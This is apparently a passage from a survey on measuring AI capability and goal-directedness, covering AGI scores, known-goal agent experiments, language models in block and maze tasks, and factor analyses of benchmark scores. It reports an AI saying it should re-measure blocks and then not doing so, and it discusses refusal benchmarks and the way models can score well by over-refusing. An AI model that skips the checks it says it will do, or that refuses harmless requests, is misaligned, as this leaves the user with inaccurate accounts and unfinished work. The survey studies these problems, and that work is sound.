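| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 at least equals GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. This kind of certainty is possible with a short list of domains, but Leike and Hutter ruled it out for the list of all computable environments. The measured distance to AGI is less certain because it depends on which domains are included and how their scores are combined. If long-term memory storage were dropped from the list, GPT-5 would score 63% and GPT-4 30%. If the overall score were that of the weakest domain, both would score 0. Because the points are instead added up, a system with full marks in every other domain but no ability to retain anything new would score 90%.

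*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed without any AI in mind, from the choices that Hendrycks and colleagues made in applying it, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the domains. The theory's long record supports its account of people but doesn't justify equal weights for machines. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't state whether performing well only when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which domains to include. One standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors.

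The categories may not describe machines at all, and an attempt to fit human ability categories to language models' scores has failed. The theory's structure is unnecessary if one reads the AGI score as a checklist of things an educated adult can do, but it is necessary for inferring from a few reasoning tests that a model will reason well on others.

### Whether the definitions rank systems alike

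The published scores do not yet allow a direct comparison, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores above are all for later models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still relied on the table by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Judging by their contents, the two tests could easily give conflicting results. ARC-AGI-3 draws mainly on reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Full marks in those three domains would be worth only 30 of the 100 points in the AGI definition, and a perfect score on the games doesn't guarantee full marks, because the definition's visual processing domain includes generating images and video. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore compatible with a wide range of AGI scores.

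Both sets of results point to memory as a weakness. GPT-5 got no points for storing new information, and the newer models gained 30 to 48 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved their reasoning. The abilities involved are slightly different, though. The games require a model to remember what happened earlier in the same session, while the AGI definition requires it to retain what it learned in previous sessions.

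If researchers score the same models on both tests, they should choose models of similar overall strength. Almost any test would rank GPT-5 above GPT-4, so agreement about that pair would be very weak evidence that the two definitions measure the same construct. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be a more informative pair, provided both tests give them the same kind of memory.

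## Experiments on agents whose goals are known

Researchers who build a system themselves know its goal or level of skill before they apply any measure, so they can check definitions against that knowledge as well as against one another. Similarly, patients with confirmed tuberculosis provided known cases for checking Hui and Walter's estimates of how often the skin tests missed the disease.

### What a known case can test

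Researchers can set an agent's goal in several ways. They can choose a reward, calculate the best behaviour for it and program the agent to follow that behaviour, so they know exactly which reward the behaviour maximises. They can train a program on a reward, although it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. They can also write the goal into a language model's prompt, but habits from training also influence what the model does. Researchers are therefore least certain about the goals of the agents that most resemble real AI systems.

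Failing such a check is more informative than passing it. If a measure scores a random program above one that always reaches its goal, the measure or the code is wrong. A measure that ranks the two correctly may still be responding to some other difference between them, such as how often they stand still.

Passing is also weak evidence about conditions that the check did not cover. Bellot and colleagues prove a precise version of this for predicting an agent's choices. In their example of the medical AI that has to treat patients on a blood-pressure drug, let p be the share of the original patients who already had good blood pressure, and let s₁ and s₀ be the success rates of treatments 1 and 0 among them. If the AI sees nothing else about a patient, an observer can be sure that it will not choose treatment 0 only when

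p × s₁ − p × s₀ > 1 − p.

In the example, s₁ is 100%, s₀ is 50% and p is 40%, so the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. For the left side to be larger at these success rates, more than two thirds of the original patients would need to have had good blood pressure. By the same reasoning, a measure that works in a test world is most trustworthy in conditions that made up a large part of the test.

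### Wider goals in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues used a simulated world called CliffWorld to test MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. In CliffWorld, a program starts in the top left corner of a 4-by-10 grid and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and with probability 0.3 the wind carries the program one extra square upwards. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

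Each program received two scores. The known-goal score uses the reward the researchers had set. For the unknown-goal score, they ignored that reward and trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicts the program's moves. Both scores add up over all the moves in a run, so they are much higher than the mouse's maximum of 0.69.

The first experiment varied the programs' competence by having each program make a random move with some fixed probability and the best move otherwise. As that probability rose from 10% to 90%, the known-goal score fell from 2.4 to 0.008 and the unknown-goal score from 26.1 to 0.09. Both scores therefore rise with competence, as they should.

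The size of the known-goal score is harder to interpret. A program that makes the best move at least 90% of the time scores only 2.4, while the optimal programs in the second experiment score at least 16.8. This is probably because MEG compares a program with the most random behaviour that earns the same average reward. Random moves beside a cliff lose so much reward that even a few bring the average down to what a nearly random program could earn. The search for an unknown goal can avoid this by finding a utility function under which the same mistakes lose less utility. A low known-goal score can therefore reflect rare mistakes that lose a lot of reward, rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

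In the second experiment, every program behaved optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four along the top row and the last column.

| Width of the goal region | Known-goal score | Unknown-goal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score drops as the goal gets wider, apart from a slight rise at width 4. A wider goal is easier to reach, so many ways of behaving do well on it, and doing well is weaker evidence that a program is pursuing it. The unknown-goal score stays between 32 and 35 because an optimal program heads for the nearest goal squares and ignores the others. The search can find a utility function that rewards only those nearest squares, which predicts the program's moves better than the real reward does.

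The two scores thus measure different things, and neither is wrong. The search found a goal that fits the same behaviour but is narrower than the one the researchers set. A high unknown-goal score is therefore evidence that a program pursues some goal, but not that the best-fitting utility function is the one its designers chose.

The first row also reveals an error in the estimates. The unknown-goal score is defined as the maximum over all the utility functions that the neural network can represent. If the real reward is one of them, the maximum must be at least 37.8, but the search returned 34.3, at least 9% too low. The gap is larger than the reported margin of 2.6. This comparison is possible only because the real goal is known. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can stop at a local optimum and that its result is a lower bound. The unknown-goal scores for the wider goals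 may also be too low, but the known-goal scores there are too small to reveal it.

### A classifier for the training signal

Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the environment, which is impractical for large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to replace the calculation with a classifier that learns from examples. They generated policies (rules for choosing actions) in three ways:

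- by choosing every action at random
- by giving every part of an environment a random reward and finding a nearly optimal policy
- by doing the same with a sparse reward, which is close to zero almost everywhere

They treat a sparse reward as a simple goal that demands looking further ahead.

A classifier then learns to tell two of these kinds apart. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives a policy the probability p of being the more goal-directed kind, Bayes' rule turns this into a score:

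G = p / (1 − p).

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, meaning that the more goal-directed method is four times as likely to produce it.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small random environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, and the second was how many other states it could reach from the ones it visited. This makes sense, since a program that seeks reward should move around and keep many states within reach. But in these environments the classifiers could not reliably separate sparse rewards from ordinary ones.

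Xu and Rivera did better in Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. A classifier learned to separate 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on ordinary ones. Xu and Rivera then damaged some working taxi policies by changing 70 to 80 actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its behaviour was no longer optimal for any set of values. The classifier's ratings should have dropped, but they hardly changed. Another alteration swapped all the actions in pairs but kept the taxi still wherever it had been still before, and the ratings again did not change. The classifier seemed to have learned how often a policy stays in place.

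This result could also count against the definition of coherence that Xu and Rivera used to damage the policies. They found that a taxi policy moved further from that definition's ideal during training, which would be unexpected if the definition captured the pursuit of a goal. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a check can fail because of a flaw in the measure or in the theory behind the check. Xu and Rivera call these tests inconclusive.

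They also applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on mathematics problems using the error on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others using the error on only one random token per text. The classifier's input was the models' activations, the numbers a network's internal units produce as it processes text. It classified copies trained on a different set of problems with over 70% accuracy. It placed copies trained on ten tokens per text between the two groups, although it had not been trained on any such copies. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method with a sparse signal, as sparsely trained about 66% of the time.

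The classifier's transfer to new problems is evidence that it found something real in the activations, but that may not be goal-directedness. The researchers knew how they had trained each copy but didn't know what goal it had, and only their theory connects a sparse signal with stronger pursuit of goals. A copy trained on one token per text also gets less information from each example, so the classifier might be detecting how much each copy learned. Xu and Rivera point out that the classifier may have learned quirks of their training process, and that they have no true labels to check it against outside toy examples. A better test would compare copies that received equal amounts of training, some from sparse signals and others from full ones.

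### Three levels of agency in a maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to distinguish low, intermediate and high levels of agency. Empowerment is the information that an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. Their agent follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that should reduce its uncertainty and bring about the observations it prefers.

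The agent starts in a T-shaped maze and can move left, right, or to a cue that shows where the cheese is. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the other side has an electric shock. Moving left or right traps the agent there, so it keeps observing whatever it found. The researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand to match the real maze.

| Situation | Moves with distinguishable results | Empowerment | Label |
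|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped on the left or right | 1 | 0 bits | Low agency |
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High agency |

At the start, left and right count as a single option because each leads to cheese half the time and a shock half the time. Once the agent has seen the cue, it knows what each move leads to, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, the maximum for three moves.

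This clearly demonstrates that gaining information can increase an agent's control, but it does little to validate empowerment. The labels describe the same agent in three situations, and Wilson and colleagues assigned them according to the empowerment they had calculated, so the test could not have failed. An independent test would start with several agents that differ in some other respect, such as the accuracy of their beliefs, and check whether empowerment ranks them as expected.

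The levels also depend on details that have nothing to do with the agent. Wilson and colleagues report that in the standard software version of the maze, the observations include the agent's position, so every move has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. They also report that if one counts only the actions the agent would choose given its preferences, an agent that likes cheese always has an empowerment of 0, because it always goes to the cue first and then to the cheese.

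### Having a capability and using it

With language models, researchers again have to separate a lack of skill from a lack of agency. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

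Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest of five blocks, whose heights vary evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Random pairs average 15 cm and the best pairs average 17.5 cm. Model A measures accurately enough to average 17 cm if it takes care, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random pairs out of the 2 cm it could gain, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Model B measures less accurately and could average 16.5 cm at best. If it does, it scores 1 because it makes full use of its ability, even though its towers are no taller on average than Model A's.

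Everitt and colleagues use four main tasks. To estimate the result a model would get if it fully used its capabilities, they test each part of a task separately. For the tower task, they record the model's errors when it only has to measure a block. A simulation then adds errors like these to the true heights, picks the pair of blocks that is tallest by the resulting heights, and repeats this 10,000 times.

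| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks with a noisy instrument and stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Build those towers move by move, with random disturbances and distracting text |
| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build the two towers |

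In March and April 2025, the experiments tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models fell short mainly in measuring the blocks. A single reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and averaging four readings halves that error. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, said it should probably measure them again, and then built its towers without doing so.

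Goal-directedness scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than task success would suggest. No model was perfect on the plan-and-execute task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built specified towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on the full task.

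The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two further tests produced similar orders, with exceptions. One counted how many readings a model took, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was out of place. The other recorded whether a model rebuilt a tower after it collapsed, and the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Psychologists would call the similar orders evidence of convergent validity and the weak relation to task success evidence of discriminant validity.

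Some of the agreement may come from errors that the tests share. All the tests involve blocks, and three of the four main tasks use the same estimates of how well a model can think of, evaluate and choose arrangements. If those estimates are too high for one model, its goal-directedness will look too low on all three tasks. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models, and failing to finish might be a sign of weak goal-directedness.

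More fundamentally, the gap between the parts and the whole may not measure motivation at all, since a model might lack the skill of keeping track of several jobs at once. Everitt and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, that models do worse simply because longer tasks involve more text. They led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the undivided task. Length was therefore not the whole explanation, but the models also didn't have to decide when to move on to the next part.

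Prompts provide more direct evidence. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. The encouragement contained no information about measuring blocks, so at least part of the gap seems to come from the model not using skills it had. But the encouraged model still performed far below what its skills allowed, and the experiment does not show whether effort or coordination accounts for the rest.

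The study makes a good case that using a capability is different from having it, at least in this block world. But a low score does not necessarily mean weak agency, because developers may have trained a model to pursue goals besides the one in the prompt, such as keeping its answers short or finishing quickly. A model that pursued brevity very consistently would take few readings and score badly on goal-directedness towards tall towers.

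### Behaviour and internal representations

A model can also fail because it has misread the situation, which tests of separate skills may not reveal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore compared a model's behaviour with information extracted from its activations. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes to a marked goal square. It saw the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time.

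The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open rooms to dense labyrinths. The model made 10 attempts at each of 300 mazes. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest labyrinths.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the success rate or the share of optimal moves, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95. The model passed this test, which resembles Regnault's test of whether thermometers of one type agree with each other. Its performance therefore does not depend much on a maze's orientation, but a simple route-finding program would pass too.

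When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched a key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not optimal went towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected it in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes.

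The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The prompt for these mazes is another possible cause, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key must come first. Either way, something besides the goal in the prompt influenced the model's behaviour. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key and no door, so an evaluator who scored only success would have missed this influence.

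The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to use the model's activations to identify what each square of the maze contained. In 11 by 11 mazes, a non-linear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. The non-linear probe usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but was less accurate about walls. After the model reasoned about its next step, this probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. This suggests that, as it reasons, the model replaces a rough map of the maze with a decision about what to do next.

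Arghal and colleagues treat the decoded map as the model's belief about the maze and test whether its mistakes would be correct moves if that belief were true. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise belief about the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure should be compared with the rate expected by chance. There are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so many mistakes would be optimal even on an inaccurate map.

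The real maze also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, at about 87% against 82.5%. If the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, one would expect the map to predict better. The researchers think it did worse because they reduced a blurred map to a single most likely position for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real maze did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal, whether or not the map reflects a belief.

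Changing the activations could show whether the model uses the information that the probes find. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all the layers always did. The information that guides the model's moves therefore seems to be spread over many layers, and the researchers have not shown that the map they decoded from one layer affects those moves.

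Rajcic and Søgaard object that methods of this kind assume that goals correspond to distinct states inside a model. The probes in this study located the goal square, which is not the same as finding a goal, because a model prompted to avoid that square would also need to represent its location. Repeating the experiment with instructions to reach the square and to avoid it could help separate a representation of the square's location from the aim of reaching it.

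### What one model in one kind of task can show

A single model is enough to refute a general claim. The useless key, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that a model that reliably reaches its assigned goal responds only to that goal. One model can also show that a method is feasible, such as using a probe to recover a rough map from activations. But it cannot show whether a measure ranks models correctly. Running it 3,000 times instead of 300 does not help, because the extra runs only make the estimates for that model more precise.

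The choice of task also limits the conclusions. Arghal and colleagues first tried mazes in which the model could see only its surroundings, but GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and walking towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, had similar trouble. They therefore used fully visible mazes, where they could more easily distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness. This was sensible for a first experiment, but it left out exploration and memory, which matter for many real tasks. The later success of newer models on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that researchers could now return to partly visible mazes.

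Even eight models provide little evidence about whether two measures agree. If two scores had a correlation of 0.7 across eight independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.94. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the real uncertainty is greater. A stronger experiment would train many models and vary the strength of the goal and the level of skill independently. A good measure of goal-directedness should then change with the strength of the goal but not with the level of skill, including in environments that the researchers did not use to develop it.

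## The statistical structure of benchmark scores

Everitt and colleagues compared eight language models. Researchers who study capability can compare hundreds, because public leaderboards record models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. They can use factor analysis to estimate how many latent variables it takes to explain those scores. If one is enough, a single number can summarise a model's capabilities with little loss of information. If it takes several, two models with the same overall score may be good at quite different things.

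### From a table of scores to a number of factors

A factor study starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher calculates the correlation between every two columns. In the earlier example with two coding and two translation benchmarks, the correlation is 0.64 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.32 between a coding benchmark and a translation benchmark.

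The researcher then looks for weighted combinations of the benchmarks, called principal components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue, in units where each benchmark contributes 1. In the example the eigenvalues are 2.28, 1.00, 0.36 and 0.36, which add up to 4. The component with the largest eigenvalue is an equally weighted average of all four benchmarks, and it accounts for 2.28 / 4 = 57% of the variance. The component with eigenvalue 1.00 is the difference between coding and translation, and it accounts for 25%.

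A component summarises all the variance in the scores, including error, while a factor covers only the variance the benchmarks share. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. In the version of the example with a general ability, that ability has a loading of 0.69 on each benchmark, so it explains 48% of the variance, compared with 57% for the component.

Random numbers also produce some large eigenvalues, especially in small samples. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in most of the random tables, usually 95%.

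This test can miss real factors. With four benchmarks, the second-largest eigenvalue of a random table tends to be slightly above 1, so the 1.00 in the example would usually fail. The researcher would report one factor, although the scores could come from two abilities that correlate at only 0.5. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that parallel analysis based on components tends to find too few factors. A variant based on factors is less prone to this.

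After choosing a number of factors, the researcher checks how well the model reproduces the observed correlations. Two common fit indices are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))],

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

Here χ² measures the gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, df is the number of constraints left to check once the researcher has estimated the loadings, and N is the number of language models in the table. For a correct factor model, χ² averages about df, so the RMSEA is close to 0. Terms with subscript 0 come from a baseline model in which no two benchmarks correlate, so CFI is the share of the baseline's excess misfit that the factors remove. Researchers usually want a CFI above 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.06, though some accept an RMSEA up to 0.08.

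### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark. They believed theirs was the first study of this kind. They chose the number of factors by the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and got three: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (the ability to predict text). Together these explained 82% of the variance.

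The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample, since 29 models are very few for estimating the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave nearly the same three groups of tasks. But it used the same 29 models, so it could not correct for anything unusual about them.

The reasoning factor in particular depended heavily on two models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the two largest versions of InstructGPT. They scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Together they account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor largely reflects the difference between these two closely related models and the rest.

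The study is better evidence that capabilities did not all vary together in early models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with higher reasoning scores (0.44) and lower language modelling scores (−0.50). A general capability could still underlie the three factors, which correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* used a much larger sample of models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They chose 12 tests to represent four categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities: reasoning about new problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. They then fitted a statistical model with these four abilities and a general factor above them.

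It failed, giving two of the four abilities negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest why. HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday scenarios, was supposed to measure reasoning, but it correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests and at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading. The human categories therefore lacked both convergent and discriminant validity.

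Parallel analysis gave one factor, but a model with one factor did not fit well either. Ilić and Gignac finally settled on a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests with shared errors. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. The model had a χ² of 250.42 with 44 constraints and 591 language models, so

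RMSEA = √[(250.42 − 44) / (44 × 590)] = 0.089.

This is above even the looser limit, but the CFI was 0.984, and Ilić and Gignac accepted the model partly because another fit index was very good. They had arrived at the model's structure by examining the same data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it than for a model specified in advance.

The general factor hardly depends on those adjustments, because all 66 correlations between the tests were positive and averaged 0.73. Its meaning is less clear. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a single collection of multiple-choice questions, so they may share errors. Ilić and Gignac also point out that none of the tests covered spatial ability, and that a narrow set of tests can inflate a general factor. They called their factor "artificial general ability" because they thought it might reflect learned achievement more than intelligence.

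### One factor in newer benchmarks

By 2026 there were harder benchmarks and many stronger models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

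Two of the benchmarks are agentic, meaning that the model has to carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a question. Terminal-Bench, where the model works through a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83 on the general factor, and τ-Bench, where it deals with customers and uses software tools, had a loading of 0.82. Models that do well on exams therefore mostly do well on these tasks too. The general factor leaves about a third of the variance in each benchmark unexplained, and a separate agentic skill could account for some of it. If the two benchmarks had only the general factor in common, they would correlate at 0.83 × 0.82 = 0.68, so a correlation well above that would suggest a separate agentic skill.

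Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis supports the claim that an AI model's score on one of their ten benchmarks is a good guide to its scores on the others. It does not establish their stronger conclusion, that many current benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. They report no CFI or RMSEA for the factor, and Ilić and Gignac's data show that parallel analysis can give one factor even when a one-factor model fits badly.

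The research organisation Epoch AI found much the same without fitting a factor model. It compared how 15 benchmarks rank models, using only pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Discriminant validity requires a gap in this direction, but the gap is small. A typical benchmark predicts how models rank in other categories almost as well as it predicts how they rank in its own.

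Some of these correlations rest on very little data. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The medians are more reliable than any single correlation, though the benchmark pairs are not independent, since many involve the same models.

### The component called "Claudiness"

Benchmark scores can have a strong general factor and still show a pattern in the remaining variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its largest weights were positive. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

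| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight on the borderline component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Do office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
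| Video-MME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The analyst first read the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and apparently bad at mathematics too. A colleague looked at the weights and said that the component distinguished Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from other models. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

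The component does not cleanly separate agentic tasks from others. The four benchmarks with large positive weights are all agentic, but SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, is also agentic and does not have a large weight. The benchmarks at the other end test vision and very hard mathematics rather than question-answering in general. Researchers also cannot tell from these data whether the component reflects an agentic ability or the habits of one developer, because the models that scored highest on it all came from the same company. To tell the two apart, they would need models from several companies that had put similar effort into agentic training.

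Few models have a score on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models. This spreads patterns from tested models to untested ones, which could partly explain a borderline component. The models at both ends date from 2024 and 2025, and a developer's priorities can change from one generation to the next. The component is reasonable evidence that benchmark scores reflect something besides general capability and noise, but weak evidence about what that is.

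### Safety benchmarks behave differently

A table of language models' scores does not always yield a dominant general factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found no such factor when they tested models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. They fitted an item response model to each benchmark to estimate each language model's ability on it, then analysed the correlations between the eight abilities for the 134 models with complete data.

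A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. The three factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

One factor was not enough to account for the correlations between scores. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). An average of all eight scores would therefore hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and a model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

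The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. Parallel analysis gave three factors in one version and two in another, and the RMSEA never reached an acceptable level. Two of the three factors rest on only two benchmarks each. The researchers also fitted models to the answers to individual questions and tested them on held-out language models. The log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, by 6,794 with a third and by 2,286 with a fourth. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use three for description.

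These results are not evidence against a general capability, because a model's willingness to refuse is a behavioral tendency rather than an ability. But they do show that this method does not automatically produce a dominant factor when applied to language models, so a dominant factor in capability benchmarks reflects something about those scores.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors | Variance explained |
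|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 65.6% by the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (safety) | 134 | 8 | 3, or at least 2 | 77% by three, 47% by one |

### Why the number of factors varies

The choice of benchmarks matters most. A factor can appear only if several benchmarks depend on it, as the earlier history quiz example showed. Burnell and colleagues found a language modelling factor because they included four tests of it. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Haznitrama and colleagues included any such tests, so that factor could not have appeared in their results, whatever the models were like. The *ADELE technical blog*, on a project that rates tasks by the abilities they demand, attributes such conflicting results partly to test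 sets that are too narrow. It notes that psychologists needed decades of research to cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different selection of tests.

A general factor explains less of the variance in benchmark scores when the models differ less in general ability. Suppose it explains 75% of the variance in a benchmark across all kinds of models, and a researcher then keeps only leading models, which differ half as much in general ability. Halving the spread divides the factor's variance by four, from 75 units to about 19, while the other 25 units stay the same. The factor's share therefore drops to 43%. Benchmarks can thus share a strong general factor across a broad sample and still rank two leading models differently. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, which correlate highly across the years even though current models differ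 on them.

Much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from release dates, since newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the largest component of scores on five benchmarks accounts for 90% of the variance across 19 models. Release date alone explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% in GPQA Diamond. Even if the two benchmarks shared only this trend, they would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58.

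Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark's scores, leaving how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date. All ten correlations stayed positive, and the largest component still accounted for 77% of the variance, so time does not fully explain the pattern. However, 77% is not the true strength of a general capability, because if such a capability has improved over the years, subtracting the trend removes part of it. Some of what remains may reflect model size, as Kearns warned.

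Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains only four models, however. With so few, four unrelated benchmarks would give a largest component of roughly 60% on average, so the fall may be due to chance. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a breakup.

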